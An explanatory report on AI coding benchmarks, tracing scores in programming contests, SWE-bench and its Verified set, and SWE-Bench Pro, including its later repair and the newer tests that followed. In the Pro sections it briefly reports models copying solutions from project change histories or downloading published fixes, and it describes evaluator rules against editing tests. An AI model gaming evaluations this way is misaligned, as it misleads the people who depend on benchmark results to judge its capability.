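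GPT-5.2, from December 2025, solved 5 of 15 Hard problems in a later set. That is clear progress from zero, but with so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 58%.

Ficek and colleagues also ran open models on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, without separating the results by difficulty. GLM-5.2 did best, solving 83.8% of the problems with one attempt each. The small model they trained rose from 17.6% to 71.6%.

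### Live contests and company tests

Live contests avoid some of the problems with simulated ratings. The problems are new, the time limit is real, and the human contestants are working at the same moment. The main results since 2024 differ in how much of this they have:

| Contest | AI result | Human comparison | Who ran or graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI: 213 of 600 points | 49th percentile | Live entry with the IOI committee's permission, through a portal hosted by a member of its technical committee |
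| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | OpenAI: second place | One person finished higher | Live at the event |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: gold-medal level | Five of 330 people scored higher | Ranking announced by an OpenAI researcher |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 | Contest judges, outside the official standings |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | Sakana AI: first place | 804 people finished lower | Live contest; result announced by Sakana AI |
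| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm | OpenAI: 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | Best person scored 4,300 | Exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 of 600 points | Best person scored 498.27 | NVIDIA's own run, which the IOI did not supervise |

OpenAI says its system had the same five hours as the teams at the 2025 ICPC finals and submitted its programs to the contest's own judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI used several general reasoning models and had not trained them specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. No human team solved all twelve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level.

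Some later claims of ICPC gold have much weaker support. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports gold-level results for ByteDance's model in five ICPC contests from late 2025, including the world finals. ByteDance ran the test itself, let the model write eight independent programs per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. The model solved 73.02% of the problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gold-level scores on the 2025 ICPC and IOI problems, for an open model with 30 billion parameters. These tests are useful for comparing models, but they are not contest results.

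AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds both algorithm and heuristic contests. The algorithm problems have exact answers, like those at the IOI. The heuristic problems are too hard to solve optimally, so the program with the best approximate answer wins. At the heuristic finals in July 2025, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho.

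Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, won a four-hour heuristic contest that December with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The task was to plan production in a factory where machines make other machines. Using the two models cost about $1,300. One win is weak evidence that the agent is consistently better than human programmers. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) notes that it had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. The agent's overall results corresponded to 66th place among active users.

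OpenAI then won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least several more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The algorithm contest was a good test of the weakness that LiveCodeBench Pro had found a year earlier. Psyho said AtCoder's problems in this division require a lot of thought but relatively little code. OpenAI's system had no internet access. It had two problems left after two hours, solved one after about three hours and finished the last before the end. All twelve human finalists failed to solve that last problem and one other. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small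 harness that let it use more computation. He added that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

NVIDIA's result at IOI 2026 came from a much larger version of the model that Ficek and colleagues had trained. The team ran it during the contest in August, before the problems were public. It had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the best human score, by Xu Qiwen of China. The team is the only source for NVIDIA's score. They say they used the contest's submission platform, but they call the run unofficial and unsupervised.

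To get the most out of the time limit, the team compressed the model. This made it 3.7 times faster, so it could write many more programs, but lowered its score on IOI 2025 with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%. For each problem, the model generated 200 candidates in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. The system submitted ten programs per round, and in the final round it chose them by running all the candidates on 100 test inputs that the model had helped create.

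The system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once, so Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. Chance also affected the score. In five runs of their standard procedure after the contest, the system averaged 521.72 points, but its lowest score was 495.0, about three points below Xu's.

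## How did scores on real GitHub issues rise from 2% to over 90%?

In October 2023, the best model in the first SWE-bench test resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 95% for its model Claude Fable 5. The first figure covers all 2,294 tasks, while the second covers a selection of 500. One system tested on both sets scored twice as high on the smaller one. On the 500 tasks, published scores rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

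### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's developers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects. They kept a pull request only if it met three conditions:

- The project had merged it.
- Its text or commit messages linked it to an issue that it resolved.
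- It changed the project's test files, which suggests that the developer had written a test for the fix.

This left 11,407 candidates. To get old versions of each project running again, the team worked out by hand which Python version and libraries each release needed. Failed installations and unsuitable tests then eliminated about 80% of the candidates, leaving 2,294, or about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

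The task description consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before the developer started on the fix. It leaves out later comments because they might give away the solution. The average description has 195 words, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The average reference patch changes 33 lines in 1.7 files, so most of the difficulty is finding the right lines and understanding the code around them.

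Two Python projects supply more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850, and SymPy supplies 386. Flask, another web framework, supplies 11. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well it handles Django and SymPy.

### Why the first score was 1.96%

Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, scored 1.96% by solving 45 tasks. The models in this test had no tools and were given only the files selected by a keyword search called BM25. It ranks files by the words they share with the issue, and the team added the top files to the prompt until it reached a length limit.

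The search often failed to find the files that the developer had changed. With a limit of 13,000 tokens, where Claude 2 did best, the search found all of these files for 26% of tasks and at least one for only 35%. On the other 65%, Claude 2 had to attempt a fix without seeing any of them.

To find out how much this mattered, Jimenez and colleagues ran a second test in which the prompt contained exactly the files from the reference patch. This more than doubled Claude 2's score, but only to 4.8%, or 110 tasks.

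Adding more files to the prompt lowered Claude 2's score. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the search found at least one right file for 58% of tasks, but the score fell to 1.22%. The extra text apparently made it harder for the model to locate the faulty code. When the team cut the right files down to the changed lines, with 15 lines on either side, the score rose to 5.9%.

Many answers also failed because of their format. In the test with file search, the evaluation program could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches. Asking for complete rewritten files instead didn't help. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 2.2% of tasks by rewriting whole files and 4.8% by writing patches. Incorrect fixes were a bigger problem than formatting. In the test with trimmed files, 68% of the patches were usable but only 5.9% of tasks were resolved, so more than nine in ten usable patches were wrong.

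The performance of the team's own model, SWE-Llama, depended heavily on which files it was given. The team trained it on pull requests from 37 other projects, always with the right files in the prompt. When the test also provided the right files, the larger version of the model resolved 91 tasks, not far behind Claude 2. It resolved only about 16 (0.70%) when given search results instead, because it had learned to edit every file it received and most of these files were irrelevant.

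Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, reached 3.79% with the same file search. Scores rose more once developers let models search the project and run code themselves. By 5 August 2024, the best such system on the public leaderboard had reached 20%, according to OpenAI.

### Lite and Verified

Testing a model on all 2,294 tasks was slow and expensive, and developers could learn little from scores near zero. Jimenez and colleagues therefore released SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects. They chose more self-contained tasks and focused on bug fixes. Lite was easier. With file search, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% on it and 1.31% on the full set. In August 2024, the best score on Lite was 43%, more than twice the best on the full set.

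OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified for a different reason. Its staff had found tasks that looked almost impossible to solve. One is based on an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a function that ignores its `copy` setting. The obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the developers decided to phase it out. The hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model that sees only the issue has practically no chance of guessing that wording.

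OpenAI had three developers check each of 1,699 random tasks. They rated the severity of two possible faults from 0 to 3: a description that was too vague, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer rated either fault 2 or 3. Developers could also exclude tasks for other serious problems.

By this strict standard, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might be unfair. Many had both faults, and 68.3% of all tasks failed the screening, which left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500. Some correct patches had failed because of installation problems, so OpenAI also worked with the SWE-bench team on new evaluation software that runs each task in a container, a packaged environment with the right libraries already installed.

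Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the open-source scaffold Agentless, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the gain seems to come from removing faulty tasks rather than from Verified having easier ones. The developers estimated that 91% of the tasks in Verified would take less than an hour, compared with 77.8% of the original tasks, but this shift is too small to explain the gain. Even if GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks, its 16% on the original set would mean that it solved about 21% of the shorter ones, and the same success rate would give it about 19% on Verified. The shorter tasks in Verified might also be easier than those in the original set, but OpenAI found that scores rose within each difficulty category too.

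The screening also removed some solvable tasks. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the screening, GPT-4o's two scores imply that it solved about 8% of those that failed it. OpenAI says the filter was probably overzealous.

### What the difficulty mix means for a score

The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long each fix would take. OpenAI describes 196 of the tasks in Verified as easy and 45 as hard, which leaves 259 in between:

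| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks | Share of Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39.2% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 51.8% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 9.0% |

These times are guesses, not measurements, for an engineer who can work out the solution. OpenAI expects that a typical software engineer would fail to solve some of the tasks.

Of the 500 tasks, 455 take a person an hour or less, so a system that solved all of those and none of the 45 longer ones would score 91%. A score of 80% or 90% therefore doesn't prove that a model can do work that takes a person more than an hour. A score of 95% means 475 solved tasks, so at least 20 of the longer ones must be among them.

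Verified is a poor way to track progress on the longest tasks because it has only 45 of them. If a new model solved all 45 and the previous one had solved none, the score would rise by only nine points.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The table's scores for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from TensorFeed, a website that collects benchmark scores. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, the one for Claude Opus 4.7 from All Things How, and the most recent one from Polinder's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (2026). Dates from December 2024 on are model release dates, and a dash means that the source gives no setup for the score.

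| Date | Model | Score | Task set | Scaffold or setting | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Full | File search, one prompt | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Top leaderboard entry | 20% | Full | Agent | The entrant |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | Agentless | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o1 | 48.9% | Verified | – | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | Verified | – | Google |
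| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified, 477 tasks | – | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | – | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Verified | – | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Verified | Average of five trials | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Verified | – | Anthropic |

The first three rows differ in model, scaffold and task set, so the rise from 1.96% to 33.2% doesn't measure improvement in models alone. For example, Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% of the full set with file search. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine results that Anthropic reported, starting with 22.0% for the same model on Verified in October 2024. If the change of tasks doubled the model's score, as it did for GPT-4o, the score would have risen to about 8%. Most of the remaining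 gain probably came from a better scaffold.

From August 2024 on, the task set has stayed almost the same, but some developers left out some of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's score of 74.9% for GPT-5 covers 477 tasks, of which the model solved about 357. Its score on all 500 would have been about 71.5% if it had failed the 23 missing tasks and about 76% if it had solved them. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

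Fable 5's score also includes answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some benchmarks than Mythos 5, the other model in the same report. On Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, two or three tasks ahead of Fable 5.

### Independent runs

Nearly all the scores in the table since August 2024 come from the company that built the model. Independent testers can use the same tools and limits for every model, which makes their comparisons fairer. However, a simple common setup may not show the highest score each model can reach.

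The research organisation Epoch AI is one such tester. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its runs use 484 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. For example, some need internet access during the tests, and others require conflicting versions of libraries. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. When Epoch AI recalculated another group's score for GPT-5 Mini without these tasks, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

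In Epoch AI's standard setup, the model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result before choosing the next. Epoch AI asks it in the prompt not to change the tests, because a sensible reorganisation of the code could otherwise make a correct fix fail. The test environment has no internet connection and no record of later changes to the project, so the model can't look up the developer's fix. Each attempt has a limit of two million tokens, not counting text the system has stored for reuse, and Epoch AI says models hardly ever reach it.

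These runs don't form one continuous series either. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested the most important models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI's standard graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

The SWE-bench team also runs its own comparison, testing every model on Verified with the same small agent, which works through typed commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed these results because they didn't come from the AI companies.

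A company's own score can differ greatly from an outside one. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the testing company vals.ai measured 69.8%, according to *Claude Sonnet 5*, a blog post from Verdent, which sells coding software. The difference is 37 tasks. Verdent also lists a vals.ai score of 75.4% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That score and OpenAI's own 74.9% for GPT-5, from four months earlier, come from different setups, so the small gap between them is not a reliable measure of improvement.

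The outside figure for Fable 5 seems to agree with Anthropic's. The website Tech Jacks Solutions says that vals.ai also lists Fable 5 at 95.00%. This would help support the highest scores, but the report is second-hand.

### The slow stretch and the later rise

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after rising more than 40 points in the previous year, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI asked whether the slowdown reflected the limits of the models or of the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores after an audit found faulty tests and signs of contamination.

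Anthropic's results flattened at about the same time. In Keenable's list, each early result improved on the one before by 9 to 16 points, and each later result by 0.52 to 3.7 points. The smallest gain is the last, from 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6. TensorFeed and All Things How report 80.8% for Opus 4.6, which would be a decline of 0.1 points. Both differences are too small to separate the two models, since a score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

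The six-point rise that OpenAI mentions is also smaller than the gap between the two measurements of Sonnet 4.5. It starts from GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, which left out 23. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23, the rise was more than nine points. Progress had clearly slowed, but these scores can't show exactly how much.

The slowdown near 80% didn't last, so it wasn't caused by a fixed ceiling in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from the same spring. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the share of unsolved tasks fell from 19.1% to 5.0%.

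This later rise comes mostly from Anthropic's models. Of the 17 models in TensorFeed's list from 11 June 2026, only four score above 81%. Three are Anthropic's, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 80.6%. Anthropic's lead is partly due to OpenAI no longer reporting scores, which leaves its newer models with no official score to compare.

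Score differences among the top models are no longer very informative. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July, one percentage point (about five tasks) higher than Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in Verified contain errors, so some of the few tasks these models still fail may be impossible to pass with a correct solution.

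## What happened when harder benchmarks replaced SWE-bench Verified?

In September 2025, when the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were around 75%, the data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro. The best model in its launch test solved 23.3% of the tasks. Nine months later, the best reported score on the same tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI recommended the new benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after judging about 30% of the tasks broken. Scale AI helped repair it, and the best system solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version, released in October. Larger budgets, clearer instructions and different grading account for part of these rises. Developers have since moved to newer tests, and the best models fail more than half the tasks on several of them.

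### Larger changes in more projects

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private, to check later whether models do unusually well on the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI publishes scores but not the code |

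The average reference patch in SWE-bench Pro changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues left out very small changes, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need an edit of only one or two lines. Pro includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. It also limits each open-source project to about 100 tasks, so no project can dominate the score the way Django does in SWE-bench.

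The requirements the team added to each task can be very specific. One task comes from Open Library, which aims to create a web page for every published book. The program has to fetch a book's details from Google Books when Amazon has none. If Google Books returns several matches for one ISBN, the program is required to log a warning and skip the book, though a programmer might reasonably have taken the first match.

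Scores fell sharply when Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the list of expected function names. GPT-5 dropped from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to hidden tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. But the requirements also settle design decisions that the model would otherwise have to make, so some of the drop may be because the work is harder without them.

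To reduce contamination, the team chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the deterrent is only legal, because the code is still on public websites. The commercial part is better protected because Scale AI bought that code from startups that had kept it private. Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the commercial part, compared with about 23% for each on the public part. The gap could be due to prior exposure to the public code or to the company code being harder.

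### From 23.3% to 80.3%

The launch score of 23.3% was for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The current version of the paper also reports 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort. It gives the same 50-turn limit for this result but mentions the $2 limit only for the lower scores. With the $2 limit in place, high effort raised GPT-5's score to only 25.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than GPT-5, rising from 17.6% with the limit to 42.7% in the newer results.

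GPT-5's score therefore rose by 18.5 of the 57 points between 23.3% and 80.3% without any change to the model. A chart that starts with the launch score overstates how much the models improved.

Newer models then raised the score further. Anthropic reported 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested all three models with the same simple scaffold, which offers only a command line. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% for Opus 4.5, 56.7% for Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore leads Opus 4.6 by about four points in the developers' figures but trails it by about six in CAIS's tests. With OpenAI's own scaffold, CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4, three points below OpenAI's figure.

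The highest scores come from the models' developers. R&D World (2026), using the companies' launch documents, lists 58.6% for GPT-5.5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 80.3% for Fable 5, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and the 0.3-point difference is only about two tasks.

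OpenAI later wrote that scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues published the first figure on 19 September 2025, and Anthropic released its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, so the rise took closer to nine months.

### The same models on both benchmarks

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and use the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It said Pro was imperfect but showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. In its tests, no model could reproduce a complete reference patch from Pro. OpenAI presented the switch as temporary while it worked on new tests.

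The table compares the same models on the two benchmarks. Anthropic reported all the Claude scores. OpenAI reported GPT-5's Verified score, which is based on 477 tasks, and Deng and colleagues reported its Pro scores.

| Model | Verified | Pro, public part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort and $2 limit on Pro | 74.9% | 23.3% | 51.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort on Pro | 74.9% | 41.8% | 33.1 |
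| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |

When OpenAI recommended switching from SWE-bench Verified to Pro, the best Verified score it cited was 80.9%. The same model scored 29 points lower on Pro, so a developer who followed the advice would have reported a lower score for an unchanged model.

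The switch also makes later progress look faster. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, released about seven months apart, the score rose 14 points on Verified and 28 points on Pro. A 28-point gain was impossible on Verified because Opus 4.5 had left only 19% of the tasks unsolved.

Measured by the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, however, progress on Pro was slightly slower than on Verified. The ratio rose from 4.2 to 19 on Verified, a factor of about 4.5, and from 1.1 to 4 on Pro, a factor of about 3.8.

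### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation

OpenAI recommended Pro for about five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation and reported the audit that found about 30% of the public tasks broken. This time OpenAI didn't name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers specifically to test models, since tasks taken from project histories had now caused problems twice.

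Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already stopped using Pro in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories. It replaced Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in its Coding Agent Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised the index score of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex (which shares its name with the 2021 model), from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. On Pro, Artificial Analysis had given this system a score of 31, about half the 58.6% OpenAI reported for the model.

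Claude Fable 5 led the revised index with 77 points. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for first place at 67, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The best systems are unlikely to have become ten points worse in a few weeks, so the index had probably changed again.

### The repaired version

Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI then revised the public part, discarding 89 of the 731 tasks and repairing 391 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The other 251 changed only through fixes to the shared grading software. During a test, the system can contact its model but nothing else on the internet. The evaluators then apply its patch to a clean copy of the project and run the hidden tests. Each attempt can take up to 50 minutes.

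They also selected 51 hard tasks and report the results on these separately. Here are eight of the eleven systems they tested:

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
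| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, so V2 can't rank the best models. Dan and colleagues say it is still useful for comparing cheaper models and open ones such as Kimi K3. They also suggest using it to check that a new version of a coding agent hasn't broken anything that used to work.

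The systems' scores differ more on the hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. But each hard task changes a system's score by two percentage points, and the team says that even this set doesn't reliably separate the top four systems.

The 80.3% score in June and the 99.4% score on V2 in October are not directly comparable, because removing 89 tasks could by itself have changed the score a lot. Claude Fable 5's 80.0% on the original 731 tasks means it solved about 585. On the remaining 642 tasks, the same answers would score 91% if all 89 discarded tasks were among its failures, or 77% if it had solved all 89.

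The repairs mostly push scores up. For example, once the team added a missing detail to the instructions for one task, five systems solved it, although no earlier run had. Blocking internet access pushes scores down, because systems can no longer download the published fix. None of the eleven systems appears among the Pro scores above, so those scores can't show how much the change of benchmark contributed.

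Another group has published its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which changes 102 tasks. A score labelled "SWE-Bench Pro" may therefore come from any of at least three task sets.

### Did the repairs favour the models that helped find the faults?

Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by running two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on all the tasks. They ran each model with two scaffolds, then used another model to assess whether the tested model or the task caused each failure.

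Reviewing only the tasks that certain models failed could inflate those models' scores. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 sound tasks, and their failures are unrelated. Reviewers check only the tasks the first model failed and wrongly discard five of them. The first model now scores 80 out of 95, or 84%. The second model had probably solved four of the five discarded tasks, so it scores 76 out of 95, or 80%, and trails an equally good model by four points.

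The team had several safeguards against this. Human engineers checked all 200 flagged tasks, and 43 stayed in the benchmark unchanged. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text. That solution then had to pass the hidden tests.

Most of the flags also didn't depend on a model failing a task. A separate review flagged 161 tasks by comparing the instructions with the tests and reference patches, without running any code. The models' failures added only 39 more. In the worst case, the engineers discarded all 39, and all were sound tasks that Opus 5 would have failed again. With them restored, Opus 5 would score 638 out of 681, or 93.7%, instead of 99.4%.

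A bias that large would matter for the ranking. If Kimi K3 would have solved all 39, its score would be 97.7%, four points ahead of Opus 5. But this requires the engineers to have been wrong about every one of these tasks, and the results give no sign of a large advantage. Fable 5.1 isn't among the models that the team names as helping with the failure review, and it finished only two tasks behind Opus 5. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra aren't on that list either, and both scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. (Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than the other two, because models from the same company may fail on similar tasks.)

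Selection probably has the opposite effect on the 51 hard tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, so the set includes some tasks that those models failed through bad luck. This makes their scores lower than they would be on new tasks of the same difficulty. Engineers also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after selection, which may have made some of those tasks easier.

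### The tests now in use

Many of the newer benchmarks use tasks that people wrote from scratch. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks in 91 projects, with tests written by hand to accept any correct solution. Every model gets only a command line as a tool. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a DeepSWE leaderboard from early October on which four models score between 71.4% and 72.3%, a difference of about one task. DeepSWE still has room for higher scores, but it no longer separates these four models.

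Vrdoljak and colleagues built a competing benchmark, ExpertCrowd-SWE, for Toptal, a network of freelance engineers. It has 100 tasks from 87 projects, written by engineers who know the code. No task may be based on a bug that someone has already fixed in public. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference patch changes 471 lines.

Unlike most of the earlier benchmarks, it gives partial credit. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are essential. If a patch fails an essential criterion, its score is capped, so a patch that earns 85% of the points might get only 60%. In 14 tasks, breaking certain rules, such as changing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero.

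Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an average score of 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%. These averages aren't comparable with resolve rates. The closest equivalent is the share of attempts that earn full credit, which is 26.6% for Opus 5.5 and 23.4% for Astra. The scores are low because the team deliberately selected tasks that are difficult for current models.

Opus 5.5's lead isn't statistically significant, and it may depend on how the team handled unfinished attempts. The team excluded and repeated any attempt that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and never with Astra. If those 27 attempts had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would average about 64%, level with Astra. Counting them as zeros is the harshest option, since an unfinished attempt could still earn some points.

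FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which promotes the company's own model, lists scores on FrontierCode 2.0 of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, so the Fable line gained almost 17 points in one update. The same document lists 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 65.5% for Astra on FrontierSWE, a small set of very large projects with partial credit.

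Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode independently, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. An attempt scores zero if the model looked at forbidden solution material. By late November 2026, the index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* included FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and part of SWE Atlas. It no longer included DeepSWE, which had replaced Pro in June.

Terminal-Bench tests how well models work at a command line in many fields, including software engineering, so its overall scores only partly measure coding. Its scores also show how a new version can interrupt a trend. R&D World lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on version 2.1, while the best model on version 3.0 in July, Claude Opus 5, scored 43.5%. The index now uses version 4.1, which has 66 tasks.

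Scale AI's SWE Atlas has separate tests for answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* describes the question-answering test, which has 124 tasks. In one, the model must find out what a mail server does when another server stops responding, including how long it waits and what it writes to its log. Models have to run the software to answer the questions, because reading the code isn't enough. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the best models passed about 30% of the tasks when Scale AI released the test.

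SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, takes its tasks from paid freelance work. It appears in neither Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 nor the current Artificial Analysis index.

Some companies have built tests to choose models for their own products. Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want, uses one with 17 web applications. An AI agent builds each application through a series of feature requests, 241 in total, and another agent then tests the finished product in a browser. Catasta (2026) reports in *ViBench 2.0* that the three best models pass up to 98% of the individual checks but produce a fully working application in at most 65% of attempts. Even a very reliable model often leaves at least one fault because each application has about 32 checks. If each check had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass only 52% of the time.

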